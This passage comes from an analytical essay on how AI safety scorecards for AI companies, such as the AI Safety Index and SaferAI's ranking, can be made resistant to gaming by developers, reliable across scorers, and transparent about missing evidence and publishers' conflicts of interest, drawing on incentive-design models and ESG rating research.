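Awarding points in proportion to the number of tests rewards quantity. A developer that ran 1,000 routine tests would earn 100 times as many points as one that ran 10 tests and found serious faults. A publisher could count a difficult test as 50 routine ones, but developers would then have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty of their tests.

They also favour large companies. Dividing by the number of employees would correct for that, but it would bring back the incentive to move other staff to a sister company.

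Safety work often has diminishing returns. The tenth team to test a model for the same risk will probably find less than the first, yet a proportional rule gives both teams equal points. A publisher that wants to reflect this should first add up the whole group's work, then apply a formula that gives fewer points for each additional unit. Other indicators, such as whistleblowing policies, have no amount to measure.

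Letter grades are not proportional either. A developer with the top grade gains nothing from further work, and any other developer gains nothing until its score crosses the next grade boundary. Ju and colleagues note that if claims and payments must both be whole numbers, proportional division is no longer possible and no rule meets their conditions. Letter grades create a similar problem because they also come in whole steps. Publishing the numerical score beside the letter, as the Index does, at least lets readers see when two companies with different grades have nearly the same score.

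### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

A rule that resists splitting and merging can still push developers toward the wrong work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in a 1991 model, which *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes and builds on. In the model, an employee has two tasks, and putting more effort into one makes it harder to do more of the other. A stronger reward for one task therefore increases effort on it and usually reduces effort on the other.

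A simplified version of the model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a developer does m units of work that a scorecard measures, such as publishing test results, and u units that it does not measure, such as quietly fixing faults. The same engineers do both, so the developer's cost is:

(m² + u² + mu) / 2

Each unit of either kind is worth 30 to the developer even without a scorecard, and the scorecard adds s for each measured unit. The developer does more of each kind until the cost of one more unit equals its value:

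m + u/2 = 30 + s

u + m/2 = 30

| Reward from the scorecard (s) | Measured work (m) | Unmeasured work (u) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The strongest reward raises total work by half, but engineers stop fixing faults. The scorecard has therefore made the model more dangerous if its safety requires both testing and repair.

When an important task is hard to measure, Holmström and Milgrom recommend keeping rewards weak for every task, including those that are easy to measure. A scorecard's publisher can only partly follow this advice, because it decides how many points an indicator earns, but customers, regulators and journalists decide how much a good grade is worth. The publisher can still avoid basing grades mainly on things that are easy to count, and it can look for evidence of hard-to-measure work that developers may neglect,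 such as how many of the faults found in testing they fixed.

The Index's grades are consistent with this kind of shift. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade in information sharing (B+, B- and B-) and their worst in existential safety (D+, D+ and D). But publishing documents is much easier than working out how to control AI systems that exceed human abilities, so these companies might have done better on information sharing than on existential safety even without the Index.

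### How much weight to give an indicator that is easy to inflate

Suppose a publisher uses one indicator to estimate how safe each developer is, and developers differ in how well they can inflate it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this kind of problem. In its simplest form:

reported level = true level + weight × gaming ability

A higher weight makes inflation more worthwhile, so developers do more of it. The publisher multiplies the reported level by the weight and subtracts the average inflation to estimate the true level. If true levels and gaming abilities vary equally (each with a variance of 1) and are unrelated, the average squared error is:

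(1 − weight)² + weight⁴

The first part is the error from responding too little to real differences in safety. The second is the error from gaming. It grows quickly with the weight, because a higher weight both encourages inflation and passes more of it into the score.

| Weight | How the publisher might arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignore the indicator | 1.00 |
| 1 | Assume that nobody games it | 1.00 |
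| 0.68 | Keep re-estimating the weight after developers respond | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Allow for gaming in advance | 0.29 |

A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody gamed the indicator, but here it does no better than ignoring the indicator. The best weight is 0.59. Once developers respond to that weight by inflating less, the data become more reliable, and the publisher will be tempted to raise the weight to about 0.74. If it does, developers will inflate more. The publisher therefore has to commit to using the indicator less than the data seem to justify.

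The adjustment from 0.68 to 0.59 is fairly small. As long as gaming ability is unrelated to true safety, the best weight in this model is at least 79% of the weight the publisher would reach by repeated re-estimation, however easy gaming is.

The errors arise because some developers are better at gaming the rule than others. If every developer inflated its report by 10 points, the publisher could subtract 10 from each and recover the true scores. No single subtraction works if one developer adds 2 points and another adds 20.

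Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the problem to several indicators. Suppose indicator A is the result of tests that an outside laboratory repeats, and indicator B is the number of safety staff a developer reports. Both would be equally accurate if nobody gamed them, but developers' ability to inflate B varies twice as much as their ability to inflate A. Solving Ball's equations for this case, with a variance of 1 for true safety and for each indicator's ordinary error, gives these results:

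| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Re-estimate after developers respond | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Ball's best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |

The best score gives B less weight and A more weight than readers would if they could see both indicators, so that the total is still right on average. But almost all of the improvement comes from lowering B's weight after seeing how developers respond. Ball's further adjustment reduces the error by only about 0.001 here, though it could help more with other numbers.

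That last adjustment also works only if readers see the total but not the separate indicators. Readers who could see A and B would apply different weights, and developers would respond to those weights instead. The gain is too small to justify hiding a safety scorecard's evidence.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely more on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much of their credit limit they use, if length is harder to manipulate. By the same reasoning, a safety scorecard should give more weight to tests that outsiders have repeated than to job titles or a developer's own description of its work.

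### Published or hidden weights

Hiding the weights would make it harder for developers to concentrate on the most rewarding indicators. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued similarly in 1830 that civil service candidates who couldn't predict their exam questions would have to study the whole subject. Ederer and colleagues give U.S. News as a modern example. It published the weights in its law school ranking but, after evidence that schools were gaming the ranking, signalled that it would disclose less.

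In one model, an employee has two tasks, and only the employee knows which is easier. The employer announces two pay formulas in advance, each favouring a different task, and chooses between them at random after the employee has done the work.

Suppose a scorecard chooses between two formulas with equal probability. One gives indicator A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, and the other reverses them. A developer that put 10 units of work into A would score either 8 or 2, while one that put 5 units into each would score 5 under either formula. Both approaches average 5, so a developer that dislikes risk will balance its work, while one that cares only about the average will choose whichever indicator is easier to improve.

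Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better than hidden, random weights if the employer already knows which task the employee finds easier, if the employee's dislike of risk is too weak to make them work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Random weights work best when the employee has only a slight preference between the tasks, strongly dislikes risk, and does work whose value depends on doing both tasks well. But they require the employer to pay the employee more to accept the risk.

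In Ball's model, by contrast, random weights can't improve on fixed ones. The person being scored cares only about the average result, so uncertainty about the weights doesn't discourage gaming.

The AI Safety Index falls between these approaches, because companies know the indicators but not how much weight each reviewer will give them. The Future of Life Institute also publishes advice on how each company can improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". It advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework and governance structure.

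A reviewer with discretion can discount manipulation that a formula might reward. If a company relabels a team as safety staff, the reviewer can ignore the new name, whereas a formula may have to count the team until someone rewrites the definition. The reviewer can also see when a new safety framework copies its promises from a rival's and commits the company to very little.

But reviewers' discretion is more predictable than a random draw, because the Institute names its reviewers and a company can read their published work to guess what they care about. Outsiders also can't check afterwards which weights a reviewer used, so a company whose grade falls can't tell whether its own conduct or a reviewer's priorities changed.

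Random weights would solve the checking problem if the publisher announced the draw afterwards, but they would make the grades less useful to readers. With the two formulas above, a developer that earned 9 for indicator A and 3 for indicator B would score either 7.8 or 4.2, depending on chance. This doesn't matter in Ederer and colleagues' model, where the formula only has to motivate the employee, but a scorecard also has to show the public how safe each developer is.

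The publisher would do better to publish the weights but keep secret which claims it will check closely. After the deadline for evidence, it could draw a few indicators at random, investigate them in depth for every company, and then announce which ones it drew. Developers would have a reason to keep all their records accurate, and readers could still work out how the publisher reached each score.

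### Assumptions that don't hold for AI scorecards

In the models of Ball and of Frankel and Kartik, gaming is pure waste. But on a safety scorecard, work a company does only for the points may still be useful. If Mistral published a safety framework just to raise its grade, its staff and customers could hold the company to it. Frankel and Kartik note that their advice can reverse when the designer wants more of the activity itself. The scorecard's publisher could therefore have good reason to give a safety framework more weight than its value as evidence justifies.

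They also assume that one organisation sets the rule and can stick to it. But AI safety scorecards have several publishers and many kinds of reader. If one publisher gives an indicator less weight than the data seem to support, a rival can give it full weight and correctly claim that its ratings fit the latest evidence better. Developers would then keep inflating the indicator for the rival's scorecard.

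Ball assumes that the ability to game is unrelated to true quality. That is doubtful for AI developers, since a company with many safety researchers can probably also afford people to write up their work attractively. Frankel and Kartik allow the two to be related and still find that the best weight is lower than the one a publisher would get by re-estimating.

Both models use scores that rise smoothly, so every extra point is worth the same. Neither accounts for letter grades, which make points that cross a grade boundary far more valuable than others. A small amount of gaming could raise OpenAI's grade, because its score is just below a C+, but not DeepSeek's, because its score is well short of a D-.

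The biggest practical obstacle is the lack of data on how much developers differ in their ability to inflate each indicator, which a publisher needs to calculate the best weights. Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated the equivalent figures for a similar model, and the resulting rule outperformed one that ignored manipulation. A publisher that rates nine AI companies once or twice a year has far too few observations to estimate this. It can still roughly rank its indicators by how easily a company could inflate them without doing more safety work, and give the easiest ones less weight.

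## How can a rating be made reliable when much of the evidence is private?

Even with a good formula, scorers have to judge how many points each piece of evidence earns. A scorecard is reliable if different scorers reach the same result from the same evidence. It is valid if the result measures what matters, which here is how well a developer protects people from its models. For example, counting how often the word "safety" appears on each company's website would be very reliable but hardly valid.

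Making a rating more consistent can make it less complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains why SaferAI narrowed the evidence for its ranking. The first edition used all of a company's public documents. The newer edition uses only safety frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could favour larger companies. Scorers now read the same kind of document for every company, but a developer gets no credit for safety work that its framework doesn't mention.

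### How often do two scorers agree?

In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, two of the four authors separately scored every item as pass or fail, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

A rate of 75.6% sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree about half of the time. The paper doesn't report how many passes each scorer gave at first, so the best available guide is the final pass rate of 53.3%. If both scorers had given passes at random at that rate, their expected agreement would have been:

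0.533² + 0.467² = 0.502

The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues call it "substantial", which seems generous. The 0.51 is an estimate, but an initial pass rate of 40% would give 0.49, almost the same.

Chance produces even more agreement when nearly every company passes. Two scorers who each gave passes at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of scores.

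The 117 disagreements average about seven per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so if a company's disagreements all went the same way, the two scorers' totals would differ by about 24 points. Many of the disagreements probably cancelled out.

Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements on the commitments' vague wording, doubts about how they applied to each company, and uneven detail in companies' documents. They made their criteria more specific as they went along, so two new scorers using the final version might agree more often. Anyone can test this, because Wang and colleagues released every final score with its reasons and sources.

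SaferAI used a weaker check. One researcher gave the first scores on three of the four parts of the ranking and another on the fourth, then two more reviewed all 780 scores. Reviewers who have already seen a score may be influenced by it, and the paper reports no agreement rate. But it publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each score, so readers can look for mistakes.

### Why do sustainability ratings disagree?

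Sustainability (ESG) ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance records, mostly for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of them. The correlations between pairs of ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two ratings always rise and fall together.

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from six agencies had an average correlation of 0.54 across the 924 companies that all six rated. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues point out that credit raters all estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower defaults, and work from mature financial accounts. AI safety raters have neither a single outcome to estimate nor similarly mature records to work from.

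The researchers also measured agreement across all six raters together and got 0.55. By the standard they cite, anything below 0.667 is too low for even tentative conclusions. The estimate of 0.51 for the White House scores is on a similar scale, but it applies to single pass-or-fail marks. A company's total should be more reliable because some errors cancel out.

Berg and colleagues then divided the disagreement between ratings into three sources.

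| Source | Example | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | One agency gives labour practices more weight than another does | 6% |

Scope was as important as measurement under a second method of calculation, but weight mattered little under either method. The choice of weights can still discourage gaming, but giving every scorecard the same weights would probably do little to make their results agree.

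In this study, "scope" means the topics a rating covers, not the companies it includes. If two AI scorecards both counted safety staff, but one counted only the laboratory's staff and the other counted the whole group's, the difference would probably fall under measurement.

Agencies disagreed even about plain facts. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.59 on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

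Some of the disagreement came from agencies' general opinions of a company. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, possibly because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI scorecard could reduce the risk by having each scorer assess one indicator for every developer before starting the next.

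Sharing data seems to help. Two of the six ratings came from the same provider and probably used similar data, and measurement accounted for only 17% of the disagreement between them.

AI scorecards already disagree in similar ways. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, while the tracking site AI Lab Watch gave it 5%, though both gave Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to scope, since AI Lab Watch covers much more than safety frameworks.

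The AI Safety Index's grades for safety frameworks put Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the same order as SaferAI's overall scores, except that Google DeepMind and Meta change places. However, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for these grades, so the two results are not independent confirmations.

### Later research and the EU's new rules

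In later work, some of the same researchers argue against standardising ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found useful information in sustainability ratings despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They argue that companies could learn to manipulate a fixed measure and that researchers would have less reason to improve it. Berg (2025), in an article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects disagreement to persist because no single outcome can settle who was right. Berg favours standardising what companies disclose and leaving raters free to interpret it.

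The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) lets environmental, social and governance raters choose their own methods but makes them explain those methods, the limits of their data and their conflicts of interest. Raters should preferably score the three areas separately, and a rater that combines the scores must disclose the weights. A rated company can ask to see the data behind its rating and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result.

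Raters must also disclose any use of AI in collecting data or producing ratings, according to the rules on Lexaris. This would be a sensible rule for AI scorecards too. Wang and colleagues, for example, used an AI search tool to find extra documents and published the search scripts.

The EU's rules for ESG raters have applied since 2 July 2026, and medium and large raters already working in the EU had until 2 November to apply for authorisation, according to *ESG Rating Providers*, a page by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) reports that more detailed rules on disclosure and on separating ratings from a rater's other business followed in July. It is too early to know whether these rules have made the ratings more reliable.

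The EU's rules on sustainability ratings don't cover non-profits that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes, so the Future of Life Institute would probably be exempt even if its Index counted as a sustainability rating. But the EU says that exempt non-profits should try to meet the transparency requirements where they apply. Publishers of AI scorecards could do the same voluntarily.

### Missing and unverifiable evidence

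Two scorers can give the same rating because they both accept a false claim. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' reports, so a second reviewer would not catch a developer that exaggerated its testing.

The Institute also chose its indicators partly based on what outsiders can see. For instance, it does not assess how much companies spend protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely publish this. Leaving this spending out makes the Index more reliable but less valid, since a developer with poor security could still get a good grade.

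Reviewers can also interpret missing evidence differently. On governance and accountability, some of the Index's reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. That could mean that employees are well treated or that they are afraid to speak.

Readers can't tell how far apart the reviewers' confidential grades were. An average of 2.0 could come from two reviewers who both gave a C, or from one who gave an A and one who gave an F. The Institute has good reason to protect reviewers from pressure, but it could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone. It already has the data, so this would take almost no extra work.

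Comparison is harder because only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Reviewers had extra evidence on whistleblowing, external testing and internal use of models for those five, but had to rely on public documents for the other four. The Institute gives reviewers background on Chinese regulation, partly because companies in China may publish fewer voluntary commitments for reasons unrelated to safety.

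A publisher needs one rule for missing evidence, such as when a developer passes four of ten indicators, fails two and discloses nothing about the other four.

| Treatment of missing evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Count it as a fail | 40% |
| Leave it out of the total | 67% |
| Show the lowest and highest possible scores | 40% to 80% |

Leaving missing evidence out of the score rewards secrecy. If the developer also hid its two fails, its score would rise from 67% to 100%. Raters therefore need to treat an indicator with missing evidence differently from one that doesn't apply, such as watermarking for a company that makes no images.

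Counting missing evidence as a fail gives developers a reason to disclose, but it can punish those with a good reason for secrecy. Some sustainability raters go further and refuse a good score on any indicator if the company leaves the matching survey question blank, whatever its performance. A fairer approach is to give missing evidence no points and label it, as with a tester's undisclosed terms, and to print the range beside the main score. This would distinguish the 40% developer from one that had failed six indicators outright.

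### How a boundary can decide the ranking

Even when all the figures are public and correct, the ranking can depend on which parts of each developer are counted. Suppose developer M has 40 safety staff in its AI unit and 50 in a subsidiary. M's whole group has 3,000 research staff. Developer N has 70 safety staff, 1,000 research staff and no subsidiaries.

| What the scorecard counts | M | N | Leader |
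|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in the AI unit | 40 | 70 | N |
| Safety staff in the group | 90 | 70 | M |
| Safety staff as a share of the group's research staff | 3% | 7% | N |

A scorer who counted only the AI unit would disagree with one who counted the whole corporate group about which company was ahead, even if both read the same evidence correctly. A written rule on which units to count would make them agree, but the rule could still be wrong. The number of safety staff is a better guide to how much safety work a company can do, while their share of all staff is a better guide to its priorities.

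The publisher can also work out what would reverse the ranking, so that readers can see which fact to check. M leads on the group total only if more than 30 of the subsidiary's 50 safety staff count. If 25 of the 50 worked on products unrelated to M's AI models, a scorecard that excluded irrelevant work would give M 65 and N 70. Under equity share, M would need to own more than 60% of the subsidiary to lead.

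A sensitivity test like this takes little work once the publisher has the figures, although collecting them for every subsidiary takes much more. It also gives companies several results to choose from in their press releases, so M would advertise its 90 staff and N its 7%. The publisher should therefore choose its main boundary before collecting the data, so that it cannot pick the winner by choosing the boundary afterwards. It should print the other results beside the main one and say plainly when the order changes.

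### Safeguards and their costs

A written boundary takes work, because somebody has to update its list of organisations after every merger and companies will argue about borderline cases. But those arguments would happen before grading, when nobody yet knows whose score will benefit.

The single entries for joint studies could grow into a public register of projects, in which every project has one identifier and each organisation declares its share. If X claimed 60% of a project and Y claimed 55%, the total of 115% would show that at least one share was overstated. A register would also have shown that Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, backs the Alignment Project. Several scorecards could share the register and its cost, which might also reduce disagreements about measurement.

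The declared shares could be wrong even when they add up to 100%, because partners might agree on a split that suits them. Registering small projects could also take more effort than it is worth, so the publisher would need to set a minimum size.

The publisher could ask each partner to confirm its part in the work. A public institute, for example, could confirm in a short email whether and when it tested a model. This would catch invented or exaggerated partnerships, but it would not show whether the test was any good. Confidentiality agreements may prevent some partners from answering, and a tester paid by the developer has a reason to support the developer's account.

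Evidence grades would let readers see how much of a score depends on the developer's word. The scale below is a proposal.

| Grade | Who supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider who repeated or inspected the work | A second team gets the same test result |
| 2 | The partner | A public institute confirms that it ran the test |
| 3 | The developer, in public | A technical report describes the test |
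| 4 | The developer, in private | The publisher sees a confidential document |

Suppose two developers each score 60, but one earns 50 of its points from evidence in the top two grades and the other earns only 10. The first score deserves more trust. But the grades would favour work with outside partners over equally good internal work, so a publisher should print them beside the score rather than deduct points for a low grade.

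Accepting confidential documents would help developers that can't publish details of their security. Two scorers could read the documents separately and publish only the score, the evidence grade and whether they agreed. Readers would have to trust the scorers, so this evidence belongs in the lowest grade.

Scoring all 37 of the Index's indicators for nine companies would take 333 judgements, and having a second scorer independently repeat them all would roughly double the work. Double-scoring a random quarter, or about 83, would take less work. If the scorers agreed on 75% of those, the true rate would probably be within about 9 percentage points of that figure. That estimate is accurate enough to show that the criteria need work, but double-scoring only a quarter of the judgements won't find most of the individual mistakes.

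Companies can find some mistakes if the publisher shows them the evidence before grading. As under the EU's rules, they should be able to correct facts but not negotiate grades. The publisher should then post every correction with its date. Wang and colleagues' paper, for example, gives Palantir 0% for protecting model weights in the text and 100% in the table, and readers could check a list of corrections to see which figure to use.

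A developer that reviews its own rating will report mistakes that lower its score but may not report those that raise it. Corrections will therefore tend to raise scores, especially for companies with enough staff to check every line.

Random checks can catch errors that companies don't report, and they also discourage gaming. Suppose a developer has exaggerated its record on 5 of the 37 indicators. If the publisher investigates 6 indicators chosen at random, it has a 61% chance of picking at least one of the 5. Investigating 12 raises the chance to 88%, but for nine companies that means 108 investigations instead of 54, and some will fail because the evidence is private. A publisher can't force a developer to open its files, but it can mark a refused check as missing evidence.

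### Who pays the publisher, and what does it campaign for?

All of these safeguards depend on the publisher's honesty, and publishers have their own interests. Companies pay the credit-rating agencies that rate them, so a company can shop around for a generous agency. Sustainability raters mostly earn their money from investors. A non-profit scorecard avoids both arrangements if it takes no money from developers, but its donors may have opinions about AI or own shares in the companies it rates.

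Advocacy can affect the choice of indicators. One of the AI Safety Index's indicators rewards support for the proposed ban on superintelligence, and another rewards answering the Institute's own survey. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, these two could raise a company's overall score by as much as 0.14 points. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive endorsed the ban, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so the two indicators may have decided their order.

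An organisation that campaigns on AI risk can still grade companies fairly, and it may know the subject better than a neutral newcomer. The Institute could address suspicions of bias by publishing the scores with and without the indicators that reward agreement or cooperation.

The Institute says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, but their published biographies list roles that some readers would want to consider. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator covers companies' conduct towards such regulation. David Krueger was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests count as evidence in the Index. Neither role shows that a grade was unfair, but readers can't check whether either reviewer graded the domain related to their role.

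SaferAI had a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company, and then ranked that framework third out of 12, with a score of 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in their paper and publish the reasons for G42's scores. Disclosure helps, but SaferAI was still grading work it had contributed to. EU rules bar the sustainability raters they cover from offering consulting through the same legal entity. The publisher of an AI scorecard could adopt a milder rule and have outsiders score any developer its staff have advised.

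Wang and colleagues named the fellowship that funded one author, Rishi Bommasani, and mentioned Bommasani's separate work on the EU's codes of practice for AI. A scorecard's publisher could make similar disclosures for its whole organisation in a page or two, listing its large donors, any shares its staff and reviewers hold in AI companies, any rated developer it has advised, and the laws it has campaigned for or against.
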